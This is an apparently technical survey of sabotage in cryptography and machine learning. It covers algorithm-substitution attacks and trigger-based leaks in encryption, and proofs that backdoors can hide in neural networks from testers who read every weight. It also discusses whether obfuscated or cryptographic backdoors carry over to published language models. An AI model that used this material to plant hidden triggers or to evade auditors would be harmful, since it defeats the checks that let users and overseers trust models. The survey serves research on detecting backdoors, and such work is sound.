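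A saboteur can replace the random string in a ciphertext with an encryption of the user's key, which looks just as random to anyone without the saboteur's key. In the simplest form, the program does this once and then encrypts normally. If the computer is reset, the program does this again and the same string appears twice, which a suspicious user might notice. Bellare and colleagues therefore also analysed a version that needs no memory of what it has already sent. It leaks one randomly chosen bit of the key with each ciphertext, so the saboteur has to collect several hundred ciphertexts to recover a 128-bit key. Later, stricter definitions let the tester inspect or reset the program's memory, which rules out the simple version.

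A more general attack works against almost any scheme that uses randomness, even if the scheme doesn't show its random string openly. The saboteur's key defines a secret rule that labels every possible ciphertext 0 or 1, with about half labelled each way. To leak a 1, the program chooses at random among the valid ciphertexts labelled 1. The user sees a valid, random-looking ciphertext, but the saboteur can work out its label and learn one bit of the user's key. 128 ciphertexts reveal all of a 128-bit key.

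Sabotage can be undetectable even when a scheme uses very little randomness. With seven random bits, each message has 2⁷ = 128 possible ciphertexts. Bellare and colleagues proved that a user who examines *q* ciphertexts from such a scheme has an advantage of at most *q*/2¹²⁸, plus any advantage from distinguishing the secret labelling from a truly random one. For a billion ciphertexts, the first term is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The second is negligible under a standard hardness assumption, so the subversion is *computationally undetectable*, meaning that no test that runs in feasible time has more than a negligible advantage. The saboteur has an advantage close to 1. A tester with unlimited computing power could also try every possible saboteur's key and check whether one fit the pattern.

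The remedy is to leave no choice in the program's output. Sender and receiver can each keep a counter, and the program can mix the current count into the encryption instead of a random string. Repeated messages still produce different ciphertexts because the count changes. If the receiver will accept only one ciphertext for a given key, message and count, the scheme has what Bellare and colleagues call *unique ciphertexts*. A subverted program must then either send the one valid ciphertext, which the honest program would also have sent, or send something else and violate decryptability. The saboteur's advantage is exactly 0, and the proof needs no hardness assumption.

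Removing the randomness is not sufficient by itself. Imagine a scheme whose sender always adds a zero byte to the end of the ciphertext and whose receiver ignores that byte. An honest sender has no choice to make, but a subverted one could put any of 256 values there without causing an error. Fortunately, standard designs such as GCM, which protects much web traffic, can be converted into schemes with unique ciphertexts at little cost. (A different remedy is a reverse firewall, an intermediary that re-randomises a suspect machine's messages before they leave.)

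The guarantee covers only the contents of the ciphertexts. A subverted program might encode the key in slight variations in the time between ciphertexts, or it might tamper with random values that another part of the system sends openly, as Dual EC allowed. Bellare and colleagues warn more broadly of the "danger of choice": saboteurs can hide information in the options that committees leave open for flexibility.

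### A trigger defeats the definition

Jean Paul Degabriele, Pooya Farshim and Bertram Poettering objected in 2015 that the whole positive result depended on the word "always" in the decryptability condition. A subverted program that fails to decrypt once in 2¹²⁸ messages violates the condition, so the 2014 definition excludes it. But no user would ever see the failure, so a saboteur has no reason to meet the condition.

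Degabriele and his co-authors describe a subverted program that compares each message with a secret 128-bit string. The program encrypts normally unless the two match, in which case it attaches the user's key to the ciphertext. The secret string is a trigger, and the saboteur only has to get the program to encrypt it once. They note that the trigger could also be a network address, a username or a location, which encryption software often handles along with the message and which a powerful saboteur may be able to influence.

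A user who tries *q* messages has a probability of at most *q*/2¹²⁸ of hitting the trigger, and the user's advantage in the detection game has the same bound. For a trillion messages, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The answers to all other messages are computed as in the unsubverted scheme and contain no clue about the trigger. The subversion is therefore *statistically undetectable* for a tester with black-box access, which means that no test has more than a small advantage, however much computing power it uses. The saboteur, who knows the trigger, has an advantage of almost 1. Since the attack doesn't use the encryption's randomness, it works against every practical scheme, including those with unique ciphertexts, and no scheme satisfies the definition once it allows rare errors.

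Of all the attacks in this literature, this one is most like planting a trigger in a language model. A tester's search is as hopeless as trying random 64-bit strings on a model. One difference is that an engineer with the subverted program's readable source code could find the comparison with the secret string. Degabriele and his co-authors assume that the saboteur has obscured the code well enough to prevent this. If the assumption fails, the engineer learns the trigger and can use it, so the attack lacks exclusivity.

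Decryption errors would be an unreliable sign of sabotage. An occasional failure looks like a network glitch. A saboteur who intercepts the ciphertext can also remove the attached key and forward a clean version. In a closed system with a single supplier, the saboteur may also have replaced the receiver's software.

### Detection after the fact

The same three cryptographers proposed a definition that doesn't require decryptability. They accept that users can't find an unused trigger and ask instead whether users can tell when the saboteur has gained something from it.

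In the new version, the saboteur first plays the surveillance game, with any subverted program and any choice of messages. A detector then receives a record of the messages and ciphertexts, together with the user's key, and has to guess how the referee's coin landed. It can't experiment with the program or look inside it. A scheme is *subversion resistant* if there is one efficient detector such that, for every subversion and every strategy,

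detector's advantage ≥ saboteur's advantage.

Suppose a subverted program misbehaves in one session out of ten and behaves normally in the rest. A saboteur who guesses "subverted" only on seeing misbehaviour is always right when the program is honest and right 10% of the time when it is subverted. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability of a correct guess is 55%, and the advantage is 0.1. The definition requires the detector to do at least this well. If the saboteur never uses the trigger, both the saboteur and the detector have an advantage of 0.

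Schemes with unique ciphertexts meet this standard. The detector can encrypt the recorded messages again with an unmodified copy of the algorithm and compare the results with the recorded ciphertexts. Any difference reveals the sabotage, and if there is none, the saboteur has received only what the unmodified algorithm would have sent. Schemes that use randomness still fail because each message has many valid ciphertexts, and the detector can't determine which one the unmodified algorithm would have produced.

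This restores the main finding of 2014, but with a weaker guarantee. The 2014 theorem guaranteed that the saboteur would learn nothing, while the new one guarantees only that the user could discover the leak, provided somebody keeps the records, has an honest copy of the algorithm and runs the comparison. The saboteur may already have the key by then, unless the user checks each ciphertext before sending it.

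### What steganography and later work add

Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message, for instance in the pixels of a photograph. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) proves that algorithm substitution is a form of steganography. It treats the ciphertexts of an honest encryption scheme as the innocent communication and the user's key as the hidden message. A reliable, undetectable substitution attack on the scheme exists if and only if there is a reliable, undetectable way to hide messages in its ciphertexts. The proof also shows how to turn the attack into the hiding method, and vice versa.

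The equivalence extends both of the 2014 findings beyond encryption. Berndt and Liśkiewicz derive an undetectable attack on any cryptographic algorithm with enough randomness in its output, and show that no such attack exists if the saboteur can replace only deterministic algorithms. Their definition requires that a tester, which they call a watchdog, has a negligible chance of noticing anything even when it chooses all the inputs, including the information to be leaked. A program with a secret trigger leaks too rarely to count as reliable. They also found that a universal attack, one that works without knowledge of how the scheme operates internally, can hide only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the key length in each ciphertext. This is because the attack has to generate honest ciphertexts until one happens to carry the right bits. Hiding seven bits takes about 2⁷ = 128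 attempts on average, and hiding 40 would take about a trillion. Attacks tailored to the structure of a particular scheme can leak faster.

*(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (Colombo and Vizár, 2025) considers a saboteur who both replaces the encryption algorithm and steals key material from the user's device. Cryptographers already had defences against each attack alone. The paper proves that no encryption scheme can withstand both together without outside help, but that a scheme can if it draws on randomness from an outside source that users can verify. Randomness can be part of the defence here because the suspect program no longer controls it, whereas in 2014 it was the weak point because the program generated it and nobody could check it.

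### Sabotage with no key to steal

All these definitions assume that the device holds a secret worth leaking, but many important algorithms hold none. For example, a program that checks digital signatures uses only a public key. A saboteur would want it to accept a forgery, which is much closer to making a bank's classifier approve a loan it should refuse.

*Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) defines success for a saboteur who replaces a public algorithm with a subverted one and keeps a backdoor key. It sets three requirements. *Utility* means that the saboteur can use the key to find inputs that produce whatever output they want and that have a useful form, such as that of a valid-looking website certificate. *Undetectability* means that a tester with black-box access can't tell the subverted algorithm from the honest one. *Exclusivity* means that an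 adversary can't produce a new input on which the two algorithms differ, even when given complete descriptions of both and as many of the saboteur's special inputs as they ask for.

Exclusivity implies undetectability against a tester who can only submit inputs. Such a tester can distinguish the two algorithms only by finding an input on which their outputs differ, and under exclusivity, nobody without the key can find one. The implication doesn't extend to white-box access, because the adversary in the exclusivity game has read both programs and may know that one of them contains a backdoor.

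A real attack came close to this design. In March 2024 a software engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. As Bellare, Riepel and Shea point out, the attacker could activate it with a certificate containing a signature and data of the attacker's choice. They also credit Goldwasser and colleagues' work on backdoored classifiers as an inspiration, and say their framework includes such classifiers as a special case that meets some of its requirements.

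By 2025 cryptographers had several definitions with different aims. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo (2024), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption*, describe the formal work on encryption in terms of what the 2014 games measure, which is how well the user can identify a subversion and how well the saboteur can gather information. Yeh (2025), in *SoK*, a general survey of kleptographic attacks, compares Young and Yung's tradition with the work that followed the Snowden leaks, and proposes a single definition that covers all the saboteurs' goals. Yeh also sorts earlier attacks into strong and weak ones, partly by how hard they are to detect. A claim that an attack is undetectable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the attack satisfies, and in particular what that definition allows the tester to see.

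### How far the definitions fit AI models

The definitions of undetectability and exclusivity apply fairly directly to models, because they only compare an honest object with a sabotaged one. The defences apply less well, because unique ciphertexts depend on the kind of short specification that language models lack. A user can also make a language model deterministic by always taking its most probable next word, but which word is most probable still depends on the sabotaged weights.

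| Notion in cryptography | Counterpart in AI models | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal channel | Information hidden in a model's normal-looking answers | A user who runs the model privately may never send the answers anywhere the saboteur can see them |
| Algorithm substitution | Publishing sabotaged weights in place of honest ones | **A specified algorithm against a learned one:** engineers can rewrite an encryption program from its specification, but a model has none |
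| Success in the surveillance game | Making the model misbehave on demand | **A leaked key against a changed decision:** the saboteur usually wants a different answer from the model, and the 2025 definition for public algorithms fits this better |
| Detection game | Telling a backdoored model from an honestly trained one | The game gives the tester only black-box access, whereas a downloader can read every weight |
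| Decryptability | Normal accuracy on test questions | Decryption is either right or wrong, but honest models also make mistakes, which can mask sabotage |
| Unique ciphertexts | One permitted answer to each input | Nobody can list the permitted answers of a language model |
| Subversion by a rare input | A backdoor with a trigger | A close match under black-box access, but program code can contain a visible comparison with the trigger, while a model's weights contain no such line |
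| Detection from a record of messages | Checking a log of the model's answers | The cryptographic detector recomputes the correct output, which requires an honest copy |
| Exclusivity | A backdoor that others cannot use even after seeing it at work | A close match for the loan classifier, but a fixed trigger phrase fails as soon as someone learns it |

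## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that a backdoor can be hidden in several narrow families of neural network so that a tester who reads every weight can do little better than guess whether it is there. Most of these proofs assume that a certain computational problem is hard to solve.

A saboteur may want to hide a backdoor's existence and also to stop anyone else from using it. Young and Yung's sabotaged encryption devices keep others from using the backdoor even after an engineer has opened one and found the sabotage. In neural networks, proving that a backdoor achieves one of these goals has mostly meant giving up the other.

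### What counts as undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if, whatever the training data, no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing the backdoored classifier from one produced by an honest training procedure. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number *n* that the saboteur can increase for more security. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually drops below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fraction of this form. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but one of 1/√*n* shrinks towards zero too slowly to qualify, and several later results guarantee only slow shrinkage of that sort.

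The definition has three strengths, depending on whether the tester sees only average error rates, has black-box access, or has white-box access. The saboteur can use any method, provided that the result looks right. But a backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise measuring accuracy would be an efficient test. Triggered inputs must also be extremely rare in ordinary data.

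Undetectable backdoors can be an obstacle to certifying that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method guaranteed that its classifiers had none. If a saboteur could plant a backdoor that was undetectable relative to that method, the backdoored classifier would pass every efficient test that the robust ones pass, even though a slight change to any input could flip its answer. Testers with black-box access do face this obstacle, because the first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers every training method, including any not yet invented.

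### Any classifier, if the tester can only ask questions

That first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build digital signatures. An input triggers the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature by the owner. On every other input, the backdoored classifier gives the same output as the original.

The owner, who holds the private key, can turn any input into a triggered one and choose the answer. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 positions in the input. A 512-bit signature would alter at most 513 of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. A loan application with twenty short fields would have hardly any room for the signature.

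Without the private key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor requires forging a signature, so a tester who can only submit inputs will almost certainly never see the backdoored classifier differ from the original. Someone who reads the weights can't find such an input either, because the weights contain only the public key. But they may well notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise, and so learn that the model has a backdoor.

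The owner's customers threaten exclusivity more than a reader of the weights does, because they have seen the backdoor used. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define *non-replicability* by comparing two outsiders who both have the complete model. One of them can also ask for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help makes that outsider at most negligibly better at producing a new adversarial example. The definition is comparative because most classifiers have accidental adversarial examples, which an outsider may find without help. The signature backdoor meets this definition.

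A cautious user might train the model a little further to try to damage any backdoor. Signature backdoors usually survive this, because further training depends only on the model's behaviour on the training inputs, and none of those carries a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be replaced by one of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same answers and doesn't change under standard further training. They don't claim that such a network would escape notice, and a user who saw that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

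### Two networks that hide a backdoor in their weights

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. Both concern networks with only one layer of calculations, called a hidden layer, between the input and the final decision. The honest training procedure fills the first set of weights with random numbers drawn from a bell curve and never adjusts them. It trains only the last set, which combines the hidden layer's results into a yes or a no. Researchers call this learning with *random features*.

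The saboteur follows the same procedure on the same data and tampers only with the random numbers (whether a user could check those is a separate problem). The tampered numbers have a hidden pattern, and the hardness assumption is that no efficient test can tell them from properly random ones. If that holds, no efficient test can tell the finished models apart either. If one could, anyone could check a set of random numbers for the pattern by running the rest of the honest training with them and applying the test to the model, which would contradict the assumption.

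In the first kind of network, the hidden layer computes cosines. The backdoor's secrecy depends on an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that even a quantum computer can't efficiently find the shortest steps between grid points or closely estimate their length. Much of the new quantum-resistant cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor's owner can reverse the network's decision on any input that isn't too close to the borderline by changing only a few of the input's numbers. If an input has a million numbers, the theorem allows a version in which the owner changes about a hundred (the cube root). But changing fewer numbers weakens the protection, because the lattice problem that hides the secret is smaller.

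The hidden layer of the second kind uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The owner can only change decisions from no to yes, which is enough for a firm that sells loan approvals. The theorem assumes that the *planted clique* problem is hard. Suppose there are a million people, and a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. The largest group who are all friends with one another will have a few dozen members. If somebody then picks 500 people and makes them all friends, an investigator with unlimited time could prove the interference by checking every set of 500 people until they found one in which everyone was friends. But no known efficient method reliably detects a planted group much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 here. Planted cliques are linked to neural networks through *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting whether a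 cloud of random points spreads slightly too far in one hidden direction. Anyone who could solve it efficiently in the relevant range could also detect planted cliques.

These backdoors are only computationally undetectable, so a tester with unlimited computing power could find them. The ReLU result is also weaker than cryptographers normally require because the tester's advantage tends to zero but isn't negligible, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Neither theorem establishes whether the backdoor would survive if someone then trained all the weights, as developers of modern networks do.

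The white-box backdoors are also not exclusive to their owner. The owner makes essentially the same change to every input, so anyone who can compare one triggered input with its original can trigger the backdoor on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues call these backdoors "highly replicable", and leave open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

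### Does the key give its owner any extra power?

Even before the owner has used the backdoor, outsiders may not need the key. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoors differ from accidental adversarial examples because only someone with the key can exploit them, and because the cosine network's backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input. But they didn't prove that an outsider with the weights would do worse than the owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine network, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key directly provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

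The criticism doesn't affect the proof that nobody can detect the backdoor, but it makes the backdoor much less valuable, because anyone with a copy of the model could undercut a firm that sold doctored inputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues use *backdoor strength* to compare what a key's owner can achieve against the best any efficient outsider can achieve. A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner power that nobody else has. They put the strength of the cosine network's backdoor below 1.

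### Hidden even from unlimited computing power

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a class of deep networks, which have many layers instead of one, can contain backdoors that are statistically undetectable to someone who reads every weight. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this kind lets its owner take any input and find a different one to which the model gives almost the same output. Such a pair is called a *collision*.

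A corrupt loan firm would have no use for collisions, since the doctored application would get nearly the same answer as the original. They matter more for models that turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that other software can look for similar pictures by comparing lists. There, a collision could produce a false match. For this backdoor, the strength is

(smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) ÷ (largest gap in any of the owner's collisions).

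The theorem measures concealment by *total variation distance*, the largest distinguishing advantage any test can have, however much computing power it uses. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes. With the loaded die that shows a six once in five rolls, a six is 1/30 more likely than with a fair die, and each of the other five faces is 1/150 less likely. The distance is therefore (1/30 + 5/150) ÷ 2 = 1/30, which is the best possible player's advantage after one roll.

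For a network whose first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the distance between the honest and the backdoored models is at most roughly

√(*m*/*n*),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100, this is 0.1, and the best possible tester would be right about 55% of the time. To bring the advantage down to 0.01, the first layer would have to compress its input 10,000-fold.

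The bound can't be improved much. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, achieves an advantage of about this size. "Undetectable" therefore means that the advantage is small but not negligible. A tester who obtained hundreds of separately backdoored models from the same supplier could combine the evidence, just as many rolls can expose the loaded die.

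A tester with unlimited computing power could find the owner's collisions, but this wouldn't show that the model was backdoored, because honest models have such collisions too. When a first layer squeezes a vast number of possible inputs into a few numbers, some of the results are bound to lie extremely close together. The maker of an honest model doesn't know which inputs produce them. Dual EC's constants hide their key in the same way, and there the tester's advantage is exactly 0. In these networks it is slightly higher, because some random first layers have more collisions than others and the saboteur's procedure favours them.

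Concealment therefore needs no hardness assumption, but exclusivity does, because it must be infeasible for outsiders to find good collisions of their own. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that finding them is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. If somebody discovered a fast way to solve those problems, these backdoors would remain as hard to detect as before, but outsiders could also find collisions. The same discovery would make the backdoor in the cosine network of 2022 detectable, because its concealment depends on the lattice assumption.

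The guarantee of exclusivity covers outsiders who have the model but haven't seen the backdoor in use. The owner adds the same secret to every input, so a single collision reveals the secret to anyone who sees both inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the open question from 2022. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a developer proves that they trained a model by producing a collision. The basic proof works only once. To reuse it, the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

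### Which networks the statistical result covers

The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that training never changes, and it must compress its input. The later layers can be trained, but they may stretch or shrink the distances between points only within set limits. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image file.

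Bogdanov and colleagues defend each condition as reasonable. Random compression is a standard way to simplify data, and other researchers deliberately limit stretching to make networks more robust. But the second condition is restrictive. It ensures that any collision arises in the first layer, where the proof applies, but it also prevents later layers from compressing their input. An ordinary classifier that ends in ten category scores would probably break this rule, so the paper's demonstration uses an embedding model.

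The guaranteed backdoor strength is roughly

2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ (√(*nm*) × distortion),

where the distortion is the most that the later layers can alter the ratio of two distances. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the first part is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and √(*nm*) is 1,000. Each layer with the usual settings can contribute a factor of up to 100 to the distortion. Ten layers would give 10²⁰ and leave a strength of around ten million, before constants.

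The experiments are on a much smaller scale. In one, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network that meets the three conditions can learn something useful. The backdoor also worked, giving an altered picture of an ankle boot an embedding much closer to the original's than that of another ankle boot. But this network compresses 784 numbers into 256, for which √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57. That is too large to guarantee concealment, and the paper leaves the exact distance for future work.

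In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues searched for collisions in a single layer that compressed 100 numbers into 10. With the key, the owner found a collision whose outputs differed by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best rival search method reached 0.03, a gap nearly 200 million times larger. At this size, the theorem would guarantee the owner an advantage of only about 2¹⁰ ÷ √1,000, or 32 times. However, a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail to find it, but they haven't proved this.

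### Image classifiers that people actually use

None of these theorems applies to a standard, already trained image classifier. In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues set out to cover such models in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their method works on classifiers that end in fully connected layers, in which every number in one layer can affect every number in the next. Many convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, the two main types of image model, end this way. The backdoor's owner can add one faint pattern to almost any picture and usually get the classifier to put that picture in a category chosen in advance.

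Choudhary and colleagues first had to decide what "honest" should mean. Random features are drawn from a known bell curve, but a trained model is one particular set of numbers, and nobody can describe the range of weights that honest training might have produced. They therefore create their own standard of comparison by adding random noise to some of the clean model's weights. They then prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, any efficient test's advantage in telling the backdoored model from this noisy one tends to zero as the layers get wider. As with the ReLU network of 2022, the advantage is not negligible.

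They argue that this comparison is enough. The noise is too weak to change the model's decisions, so the noisy model has no backdoor, and a reliable detector must not flag it. A detector that can't tell the noisy model from the backdoored one must either miss the backdoor or raise a false alarm about the noisy model. In the experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of pictures, so the noise did change a small share of decisions.

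Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this added noise. The theorem shows that the backdoor is hard to distinguish from harmless noise, but whether the noise itself is hard to notice remains open. The objection is serious for a user who wants to screen downloads, because the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that flags every noisy model. If few honest developers add such noise, that detector would raise few false alarms in practice.

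Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on three image datasets, for nine configurations in total. Depending on the configuration, the trigger worked on an average of 60.8% to 99.6% of images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, although the paper's text gives a range of about 1.5 to 8.5. Vision Transformers lost the least accuracy.

These losses count against the claim of undetectability. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a tester who knew the noisy model's accuracy could catch many of the backdoored ones by running ordinary test pictures. On photographs of house numbers, for example, one network averaged 94.3% with the noise alone and 85.2% with the backdoor. These results are consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow ever wider and sets no limit on the advantage at any particular size.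 The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee undetectability for these nine configurations. A downloader who had never seen the honest version might not know what accuracy to expect, and would then have to rely on other tests.

Three existing detectors did poorly. They try to reconstruct a trigger from the model and flag the model if they find a suspiciously effective one. Their mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12 overall, with 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. In most configurations, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine configurations, which is well above guessing. Each configuration had only ten backdoored and ten noisy models, so a detector that guessed could easily score 0.1 or 0.2 by luck. The results show that these three detectors are unreliable against this backdoor, but are weak evidence about detectors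 designed with it in mind.

Eggen and colleagues, including Kristian Gjøsteen, who found the bias in Dual EC's output in 2006, took another approach in the same month. A network that has learned to separate two categories must represent the difference between them somewhere in its internal calculations. Their backdoor strengthens this direction, which the network has already learned, instead of adding a new one. It makes the network classify pictures from one chosen category as another, and they report high success rates with little loss of accuracy on a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. They compare the model with what honest training would have produced, which is the comparison that matters to a user. But nobody can describe the range of honestly trained models mathematically, so they only conjecture that detection is infeasible.

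### The guarantees compared

In the table, "hiding" means concealing that a backdoor exists. How far this applies to language models and whether a user could disable a backdoor without finding it are separate questions.

| Result | Models covered | What the tester sees | What the owner can do | What hiding rests on | What exclusivity rests on | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | Choose the answer for any input | One-way functions exist | The same assumption, even after others see triggered inputs | Hiding from someone who reads the weights |
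| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | One hidden layer with random features | All weights and the training data | Reverse almost any decision | Lattice problems are hard | No exclusivity: outsiders can do better without the key | Survival under further training |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU network | One hidden layer with random features | All weights and the training data | Turn a no into a yes | Planted clique is hard | No exclusivity once others see a triggered input and its original | A negligible advantage for the tester; survival under further training |
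| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen, random, compressing first layer, limited distortion afterwards and whole-number inputs | All weights, with unlimited computing power | Find a second input with almost the same output | No assumption | Lattice problems are hard, and nobody has seen a collision | Control over what the output is; ordinary classifiers |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | All weights | Send most triggered pictures to one chosen category | Sparse PCA is hard | No guarantee | Hiding among models without added noise |
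| Eggen and colleagues | Two common types of image classifier | All weights | Send pictures from one chosen category to another | A conjecture | No guarantee | A proof of undetectability |

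## Do these proofs apply to the language models people download?

So far, no white-box proof covers a language model that a developer has trained and published in the usual way. Of two 2024 constructions that deal with language models, one needs a kind of model that nobody can yet build at a useful size. The other keeps testers from setting off the backdoor, but someone who reads the weights could notice that it is there.

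### Scrambling the whole model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) relies on *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can work out how. The paper uses a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated this way, no efficient test can determine which one it was.

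In the setting of these proofs, an honest developer trains a model, converts it into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a neural network. A saboteur follows the same steps but, before obfuscating the circuit, adds a second, malicious language model and a check that switches to that model if the prompt contains a secret code.

The proof that nobody can tell the sabotaged model from the honest one uses a hypothetical third model. Suppose the check runs a pseudorandom generator on a 128-bit code from the prompt and compares the result with a stored 256-bit number. In the third model, the stored number is truly random. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so the probability that some code produces the stored one is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The check therefore almost certainly never succeeds, so the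 third model behaves exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The sabotaged model differs from the third only in that its stored number came from the generator, and anyone who could tell that number from a random one would have broken the generator.

The trigger is harder to hide in text than in numbers, because a sentence has nothing like the final digits on a loan application, which can change without anyone noticing. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that some method exists for hiding a code in a prompt and reading it out again. Their example is a list of common typos, in which the correct spelling stands for 0 and the typo for 1. A 128-bit code would need 128 words from the list. Their backdoor for language models also lacks the exclusivity of their backdoor for classifiers, which comes from requiring a new digital signature for every input.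 They leave that problem to future work.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as "far from practical". Rough arithmetic shows why. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred logic gates, so a circuit for a model with a trillion weights would need roughly 10¹⁴ gates. The theory guarantees only that obfuscation time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. If that power were just two, obfuscation would take 10²⁸ steps, or about 300 years on a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

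Even a fast obfuscator wouldn't hide the fact that a model had been obfuscated. The theorem only compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated one, so if honest developers publish ordinary weights, a tester can reject any model that contains an obfuscated circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to obfuscate honest models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. They point out that Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without releasing the source code. But a company that wants to protect a language model in this way can keep the weights on its own servers. Developers who publish weights generally expect other people to fine-tune, merge and quantise them, and an obfuscated circuit would be poorly suited to that.

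### Hidden, or only locked

Andis Draguns and colleagues created a backdoor by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues' summary, the construction isn't fully undetectable, but no efficient adversary can trigger the backdoor, even after reading all the weights. This makes the backdoor *unelicitable*. Similarly, a website's password file holds only scrambled passwords, so a thief who steals it learns that the site checks passwords but still can't log in.

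If testers can't detect a backdoor, they usually can't trigger it without the key either, because making the model do something that models without backdoors never do would reveal it. Testers therefore can neither detect nor trigger the backdoors in the obfuscated models of Kalavasis and colleagues. This reasoning fails when models without backdoors can be made to do the same things. The backdoor in the 2022 cosine network is undetectable, but outsiders can change the network's decisions without the key because networks of that type have the same weakness even without a backdoor. This exception may well apply to language models, since users often find prompts that get around the safety training of models nobody has sabotaged.

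An auditor who tries to provoke bad behaviour will fail against either kind of backdoor and learn little from the failure. A cautious buyer can still refuse a model that contains an unexplained cryptographic check, so a saboteur who uses an unelicitable backdoor may lose a sale. The buyer cannot easily find out what the check is for. The developer might say that it proves who trained the model, and this could be true, since Bogdanov and colleagues propose that use for their own backdoor.

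The experiments in the 2026 papers that extended the theory all used image models, so whether the proofs apply to language models depends on whether those models meet the theorems' conditions.

### Where a language model breaks the conditions

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's list of numbers in a table, which is the model's first layer.

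The white-box theorems of 2022 and the statistical theorem of 2026 both require a first layer of random weights that training never changes. Developers of language models normally train every layer, including the first, so training might erase a pattern hidden in that layer's random starting weights.

Even if a developer did freeze a random table, the statistical theorem would also require whole-number inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues mention text as a natural example of discrete data, but their backdoor works by adding the same secret to any input, and the result has to be another valid input. That makes sense for the brightness of a pixel, but a token's number is only a label, so adding to it produces an unrelated word. Two texts can collide in a language model's first layer only if the tokens that differ between them have almost identical lists of numbers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens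 has about five billion pairs, and an ordinary computer could compare them all.

The same theorem limits how much the later layers may stretch or shrink distances. A useful language model should give nearly the same answer when a question is reworded, but a very different one when someone adds the word "not". Covering both cases would require allowing a large distortion of distances, which weakens the theorem's guarantee.

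Choudhary and colleagues' theorem comes closer to applying, because it starts from an already trained model. But it covers image classifiers, and Eggen and colleagues point out that the proof depends on the ReLU function. Networks increasingly use smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU instead.

### What does "clean" mean without a clean copy?

Each theorem compares a backdoored model with one produced by the honest procedure that the theorem defines, which for Kalavasis and colleagues includes obfuscation. A published language model comes with no such honest counterpart for comparison. Even its developer could get a sample of the weights that honest training might have produced only by paying to train the model again.

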